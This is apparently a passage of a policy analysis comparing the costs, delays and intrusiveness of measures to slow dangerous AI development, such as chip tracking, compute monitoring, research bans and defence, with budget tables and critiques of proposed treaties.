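Defence is valuable because it reduces the harm if an attack happens, since it does not delay anyone. If the masks prevented a tenth of a $100 trillion loss, they would be worth their $160 billion cost as long as the chance of such an attack was above 1.6%.

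## Choosing the cheapest set of measures for each period

The cheapest set of measures depends mainly on how many chips it takes to train a dangerous model. While it takes tens of thousands, governments can watch a few thousand buildings. Once hundreds are enough, they have to watch offices and university laboratories, and once a single chip is enough, they would have to watch homes. From one stage to the next, public spending on monitoring rises much less than the number of people who lose privacy.

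### What the money compares with

The closest existing budget belongs to BIS, the American export-control bureau. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the bureau received $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year and requested $450 million for 2027. These sums cover every controlled technology, not only chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), asked Congress to raise enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The increase would more than double the number of enforcement posts, to 669, and raise the number of officials working abroad from 25 to 65.

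Fines recover some of this money. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, and the Commerce Secretary argues that new agents would pay for themselves. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) puts the cost of 290 agents and 23 support staff at nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per post. The earlier guess for a data-centre inspector was $200,000. At these two rates, ten inspectors at each of 2,000 large clusters would cost between about $4 billion and $10 billion a year.

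The AI inspectors would cost roughly 20 to 50 times as much as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million a year to verification. The IAEA's member states refused to raise its budget in line with inflation even though demand for its services is growing, so a planner shouldn't assume that an AI inspectorate would get more money just because there were more chips to inspect.

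Fewer inspectors might be enough at first, because computing power is concentrated in a small number of places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Fifty inspectors at each site would cost about $2 billion a year.

Buying out chip owners is much more expensive. Epoch AI gives the capital cost of one data centre with about 700,000 H100e as $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e. At that price, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be worth $1 trillion with their buildings and equipment. The chips alone would be worth about $300 billion at the GB200's price. The cost is growing quickly. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a July New York Times forecast that the number of AI chips in data centres would double roughly every nine months.

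*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan $720–740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centres. Bank of America estimates that the figure for the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). Even $10 billion for inspectors would be little more than 1% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026.

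### The measures side by side

The first table gives the delay for each actor, assuming a danger level of 10²⁷ FLOP and the central rates of algorithmic progress. Without any measures, the small group with $10 million would wait about four years for enough compute. Entries marked as guesses rest on judgement, while the others follow from published data and the assumptions of the worked projection.

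| Measure | Covert project | State outside any agreement | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales and tracking of new chips | None for chips it has already hidden | 1.1 to 1.6 years at best, none if it has 80,000 H100e | While the law holds | About 1 year |
| Training limit, with monitoring above 1,000 H100e | Up to half a year | None | While the law holds | None |
| The same, with monitoring above 16 H100e | Half a year with 30,000 hidden H100e, none with 300,000 | None | While the law holds | 2.8 years |
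| Secrecy and limits on weights and distillation | Some months (guess) | None if it has 80,000 H100e | Some months for followers (guess) | 2 to 4 years once a dangerous model exists |
| Research ban on top of monitoring | 1.7 to 5.5 years in all with 30,000 hidden H100e (guess) | None if it has 80,000 H100e | While the law holds | 5 to 11 years more (guess) |
| Dismantling chip production | None at 6x a year | Over 10 years if it also loses its chips (guess) | While the law holds | About 2 years |
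| Sabotage and strikes | None until someone finds it | Days to a year per attack | Only if its government gives in | None |
| Defence | None | None | None | None |

The second table gives the four costs. Spending and forgone benefits are per year unless it says otherwise.

| Measure | Public spending | Forgone benefits | Who loses privacy or freedom | Risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales and tracking | Under $1 billion (estimate) | About $10 billion in sales, plus buyers' losses (estimate) | Data-centre owners and their customers | Trade retaliation |
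| Monitoring above 1,000 H100e | $4–10 billion (guess) | Hundreds of billions, from the training limit (guess) | Owners of up to 6,000 sites, besides the five largest companies | Low, apart from false alarms |
| Monitoring above 16 H100e | $2–4 billion more (guess) | Little more | Owners of up to 375,000 sites | The same |
| Secrecy and limits on weights and distillation | Under $1 billion (guess) | Small at first | Company staff, and customers who must prove who they are | Sanctions and retaliation |
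| Research ban | $11 billion (guess) | Hundreds of billions (guess) | About 50,000 researchers | Accusations that are hard to disprove |
| Dismantling chip production | $300 billion to $1 trillion once (estimate) | $1 trillion or more (guess) | Owners of chips and factories | Very high unless all major states agree |
| Sabotage and strikes | Several billion (guess) | Small unless someone strikes a data centre | Researchers, through spying | Highest |
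| Defence | $1 billion for software and $160 billion for masks, both once (guess) | Small | Buyers of DNA and similar goods | Low |

The guess for the training limit is based roughly on what companies spend on AI, which is about $1 trillion a year. The five leading developers were using 38% of the running chips in December 2025, partly to serve customers, so the spending that depends on new frontier models is probably below $400 billion a year. The benefits to users could exceed that amount.

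Almost none of the measures in the first table delay a state that already has 80,000 H100e. China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so any set of measures that leaves it outside the agreement fails. The agreement with China is therefore the most important measure, and reaching it will require the two governments to make concessions to each other.

### When the number of chips changes the problem

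The next table shows when a given amount of hardware will be enough to train, within a year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. The last two rows are for a research ban that begins in October 2026 and cuts research effort to a tenth or a hundredth, assuming progress is proportional to the square root of effort.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 H100e | 16 H100e | One H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
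| 10x (fast) | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 |
| 6x (middle) | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 3x (slow) | 2030 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 1.8x (ban, a tenth of the effort) | 2034 | 2041 | Late 2045 |
| 1.2x (ban, a hundredth of the effort) | 2050 | 2073 | 2088 |

If the danger level is 100 times higher, the dates are 2.6 years later at the middle rate and 4.2 years later at the slow rate. A government that will accept only a 5% chance of failure has to plan for the fast rate.

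### While a dangerous model needs tens of thousands of chips

Until about 2029 at the middle rate, the cheapest adequate set consists of a training limit, monitoring of every cluster above 1,000 H100e, licensing and tracking of new chip sales, and a rule against releasing the weights of models near the danger level. Hidden compute is the weak spot, because the set is adequate against covert projects only if they have well under 80,000 H100e.

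The training limit can be looser than in the draft treaty. At the middle rate, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would stay below the danger level for 2.6 years, about as long as this stage lasts. Developers could keep training models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the treaty would prohibit. The treaty's limit would last 1.3 years longer and leave a bigger margin in case the danger level is lower than expected.

This set would cost about $5–12 billion a year in public money. Sabotage, dismantling and inspections of small sites are unnecessary at this stage. The $1 billion for repairing software is worth spending even if nobody builds a dangerous model, because criminals will still attack that software.

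The choice is harder for a government that wants its plan to last beyond about 2030. A research ban adds little in the first two years, but the table of dates shows that everything after that depends on it. Each year's delay in starting the ban brings the single-chip date forward by two years if a tenth of the research continues, and by almost nine if a hundredth does. A government that chose the cheapest measures for each period separately would leave out the ban until hundreds of chips were enough for dangerous AI development, when most of the ban's value would be gone.

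Governments also have to decide whether the stock of monitored chips may keep growing. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* mentions Tom Davidson's criticism that such chips are "dry tinder", because developers could quickly redirect them to dangerous training if the agreement collapsed. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁹ FLOP, a single project controlling all 20 million H100e that existed in late 2025 could train one in about five months. With 200 million, it would need two weeks. A cap on chip production would avoid this buildup, but companies would lose much of what they are now investing.

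### When hundreds of chips are enough

From about 2029 to 2031 at the middle rate, an adequate set of measures must also include inspections of every site above 16 H100e, restrictions on large purchases of gaming cards, and the research ban if it isn't already in force. The set no longer includes satellite searches and strikes, because the clusters are too small to spot and too numerous to hit.

Preparing for attacks becomes more urgent because a small group could soon obtain a dangerous model. If novices might soon be able to make a new virus, spending $160 billion on masks compares well with the cost of tighter monitoring.

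Inspection costs would rise, but not dramatically. An agent who costs $485,000 a year and makes 50 visits costs $9,700 per visit. Annual visits to 375,000 sites would cost $2–4 billion at $5,000 to $9,700 each. If the world's stock reaches 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, as Dean forecast, and the same share stays outside the five largest owners, the maximum number of sites would rise to almost 1.9 million and the cost to $9–18 billion. The whole set of measures, including the research ban, would then cost about $25–40 billion a year, not counting the masks.

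The number of places that strangers may enter grows from at most 6,000 to hundreds of thousands. This is the first large increase in the burden the measures impose, and no budget includes it.

### When a single chip is enough

At the middle rate, one chip as fast as an H100 could train the model from about 2033. If the world then has 500 million computers with such a chip, and monitoring software costs $20 a year for each, monitoring them all would cost only $10 billion a year. But if the software missed one computer in a thousand, 500,000 machines would remain unmonitored, and any one of them could train the model.

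No set of measures in the table keeps a small group's chance below 5% in that situation, so the minimisation has no solution. Dismantling chip production would help only if governments also collected the fast computers people already owned. The realistic options are to rely on defence, to have learned by then how to build advanced AI safely, or to slow algorithmic progress early enough to postpone this stage by decades.

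| | Above 1,000 H100e | From 1,000 to 16 H100e | One H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage ends or begins (fast, middle, slow) | Ends 2028, 2029, 2030 | Ends 2030, 2031, 2034 | Begins 2031, 2033, 2037 |
| Main measures | Training limit, monitoring of large clusters, chip tracking, guarded weights | The same, plus small-site inspections, research ban and stronger defence | Defence, since blocking no longer works |
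| Measures to drop | None yet | Satellite searches and strikes | Cluster limits and most inspections |
| Public spending per year | $5–12 billion, or $16–23 billion with an early research ban | About $25–40 billion, plus $160 billion once | At least $10 billion if governments try to monitor home computers |
| People affected | Large owners | Small firms, universities and researchers | Anyone with a fast computer |

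### Losses that governments can't undo

An option has value when a decision can wait but the ability to carry it out can't. Barnett applies this idea to AI in *The Closing Window*. He describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversing it would be | What happens |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less compute; someone develops a dangerous model; someone releases a dangerous model; someone releases a model that can spread by itself |
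| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new ones; training across scattered sites improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
| Possible | Owners evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to enforce the rules |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, but most have a simple reason. Nobody can make researchers forget a method, and nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been deleted, but a government that refuses inspectors today can admit them next year.

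The bottom row is more serious than it looks because the pathways are linked. Barnett marks eight of the other fourteen pathways as possible direct causes of someone developing a dangerous model. Two of the eight, evasion of monitoring and refusal of inspections, are reversible in themselves. But if a state refuses inspections for three years and trains the model during that time, admitting inspectors afterwards won't undo the model's development.

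Barnett therefore recommends steps that he expects to cost relatively little now. Governments would locate existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would fund research on monitoring, make AI companies report on their models' capabilities, and start exchanging such information with rivals. He also suggests steering small customers towards renting chips, so that the hardware stays in large data centres.

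He doesn't put a price on these steps, but a simple test shows how much they could cost and still be worthwhile:

*act now if (chance of wanting restraint later) × (chance that early steps avoid an extra cost) × (extra cost) > cost of the early steps*

Suppose the early steps cost $1 billion a year for three years. Without them, rival governments might not trust each other's monitoring and have to switch off their AI chips for a year, losing about $1 trillion. If there is a 10% chance that governments will want restraint, and a 10% chance that the early steps will then spare them the shutdown, the expected saving is $10 billion. The steps are worth their $3 billion cost if the two chances multiplied together exceed 0.3%.

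### The cost of acting too early

Starting the expensive measures merely as a precaution also fails this test. If a research ban forgoes $300 billion a year, three years of it cost over $900 billion, far more than an expected saving of $10 billion. An early ban makes sense only for a government that already considers a catastrophe fairly likely or expects to need restraint for decades. But waiting allows algorithmic progress, which Barnett counts among the losses that are almost impossible to reverse.

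Early action can also make later action harder. Barnett points out that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it begins. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting one year before an agreement could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range). This estimate doesn't account for later detection. With 200 million H100e in the world, that share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Governments should therefore start tracking chips well before they announce any limit on using them.

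One of Barnett's steps is to steer small customers towards rented chips. This makes the hardware easier to find, but it also makes a handful of cloud companies richer and more influential, and he expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. He considers that influence reversible, but capital spending by the four largest companies rose 84% in the year to the third quarter, so reversing it could be harder than he assumes.

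His argument for acting early could also be made at any time. A point of no return is hard to recognise, which is a good reason not to wait for proof, but someone could have said the same in 2020 and could say it again in 2035. The argument is most convincing for steps that would be worthwhile even if restraint turned out to be unlikely, such as tracing chips, and gives much less support to permanent powers over researchers.

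### The argument that no cheaper plan would work

Scher and colleagues argue that a less costly plan than their treaty would not be enough. Their first reason is that everyone needs to take part. If the United States paused alone, they expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The delays in the first table support this reasoning. They would respond to a state that stays outside the treaty with export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of its projects, so the treaty has some of the same risk of conflict as deterrence.

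Some people want to stop now because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. This uncertainty justifies a safety margin but doesn't determine its size. A government that reviewed its limit every year could start with a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and keep more of the benefits, but it would have to persuade companies to accept a stricter limit later.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will be worth searching for even if new chips soon heavily outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right, since 80,000 hidden H100e can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 20 million or 200 million. They also expect voluntary registration to fail, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

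A few months earlier, however, three of the same researchers (Barnett and colleagues) suggested that a global halt to chip production might delay dangerous AI by decades, even if governments neither controlled existing chips nor restricted research. That would require a very high danger level. Google's 5 million H100e could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. For a dangerous model to stay out of Google's reach for 20 years, the danger level would have to be over 10³⁰ FLOP even if algorithms improved only 1.2x a year, and about 10⁴⁴ FLOP if they improved 6x a year. A production halt would intrude on fewer people than the treaty, but it would cost more money.

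Research restrictions are the most disputed part of the plan. Scher and colleagues defend them as the alternative to monitoring home computers, but home computers might become dangerous only after the plan ends. Without any research ban, the treaty's training limit would stay effective for roughly four to six years. Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary for a halt of more than a few months. But even if algorithms became 60 times more efficient each year, the limit would stay effective for 1.7 years, so his claim holds only if the danger level is well below 10²⁷ FLOP.

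Rationing compute for experiments might be a less intrusive way to slow research. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make the rapid improvement of AI by AI about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If ordinary progress responds in the same way, cutting research compute to about a quarter would slow progress from 6x to 1.8x a year, as much as the ban would if a tenth of the research effort continued. Inspectors already at registered data centres could enforce the ration without questioning scientists. The main reason to doubt that rationing would slow research this much is Barnett's finding that about half of past innovations needed no more than eight H100s.

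Scher and colleagues want the halt to last decades if necessary, because making superintelligence safe may be very difficult and they don't trust AI systems to solve the problem soon. But they accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. A government satisfied with that reduction could choose a cheaper plan.

One argument against relying on defence is that at least one new weapon is likely to be too hard to defend against. The example of an engineered virus supports this. The argument favours combining prevention with defence, but it doesn't show which kind of prevention is cheapest.

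The paper addresses the danger of authoritarian rule by comparing its proposed treaty with an unrestricted race, which might leave a few people in control of superintelligence. A cheaper plan could also avoid that outcome without some of the treaty's powers over researchers, so the comparison doesn't rule out such a plan. The paper also acknowledges that its balance between costs and benefits may not be the best one. The treaty would let existing chips keep running, even though a state that broke the agreement could then act quickly.

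The conclusion is well supported for a government that wants to prevent dangerous AI for decades with a low chance of failure. If a government needs only three or four years, a training limit without a research ban looks cheaper and about as effective.

### Errors that change the ranking

Using one rate of progress for every actor makes guarding weights and limiting distillation look nearly worthless. At a uniform 3x a year, the small group waits about four years for enough compute, whether or not it can learn from another actor's dangerous model. With the separate catch-up rates, the wait is about two years if the group can train on the model's answers, and there is no wait if it can download the weights. These measures, which cost under $1 billion a year, then move from the bottom of the list to near the top.

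Assuming a uniform rate of 20x leads to the opposite mistake. The treaty's limit would appear to last only 2.3 years, so a government might rush into a research ban even though that rate applies only to followers.

Treating measures as independent can exaggerate their combined effect. Suppose inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a covert project, and strikes have a 50% chance of stopping a project that has been found. Multiplying the two chances of failure gives a 10% chance that the project survives. But strikes can't stop a project that inspectors miss, so the true chance is 60%, which is the 20% chance that inspectors miss it plus the 40% chance that they find it and the strikes fail.

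Strikes may also end inspections. By March 2026, the IAEA (2026) had gone more than eight months without access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium, following the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA (2026) later reported that it had stopped all inspections on the ground in Iran in February 2026. A planner who counts on both inspections and force should assume that using force may end the inspections.

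In other cases, adding up the separate delays underestimates the combined delay. Monitoring alone delays a covert project with 30,000 hidden H100e by about half a year. A research ban alone doesn't delay a project with 80,000 H100e or more. Together, they delay the 30,000-H100e project by 1.7 to 5.5 years, because monitoring keeps it short of chips and the ban stops better algorithms from making up the shortage.

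The third error is to count only money, which amounts to setting the harm from intrusion at zero. Extending inspections from 1,000 H100e down to 16 looks cheap on that basis, at $2–4 billion a year for 2.8 years of delay against the small group. Counting intrusion also affects how that measure compares with a research ban. A ban would burden about 50,000 researchers, while monitoring home computers could burden 500 million owners. The ban is therefore less intrusive overall unless each researcher loses more than 10,000 times as much as each computer owner. Reasonable people could disagree about how those losses compare.

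### When to calculate again

At 6x a year, a calculation that is one year old overstates the compute needed by a factor of six. A limit of 1,000 H100e would have to become about 170 to give the same protection. A yearly review is therefore the minimum, and some events should prompt one at once:

| Observation | What to change |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model that can do most AI research | Use the catch-up rates for followers, and start monitoring the chips that run the model |
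| Someone steals or releases its weights | Assume that the small group has the model, and shift spending to defence |
| A new method cuts the compute needed by 10x or more | Bring every date forward by at least 1.3 years at the middle rate |
| Developers train a model across scattered sites at 1% of frontier scale, up from about 0.1% | Lower the limit on cluster size and put more effort into tracing chips |
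| Investigators find that far more than 1.5% of chips were hidden | Remove the delay credited to monitoring of covert projects |
| A factory outside the agreement starts making AI chips in volume | Recalculate the delay from export controls |

A lasting fall in data-centre spending would be a reason to relax the measures, since the stock of chips would grow more slowly and research might slow too. There is little sign of such a fall yet. In October, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Meta raised the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion.
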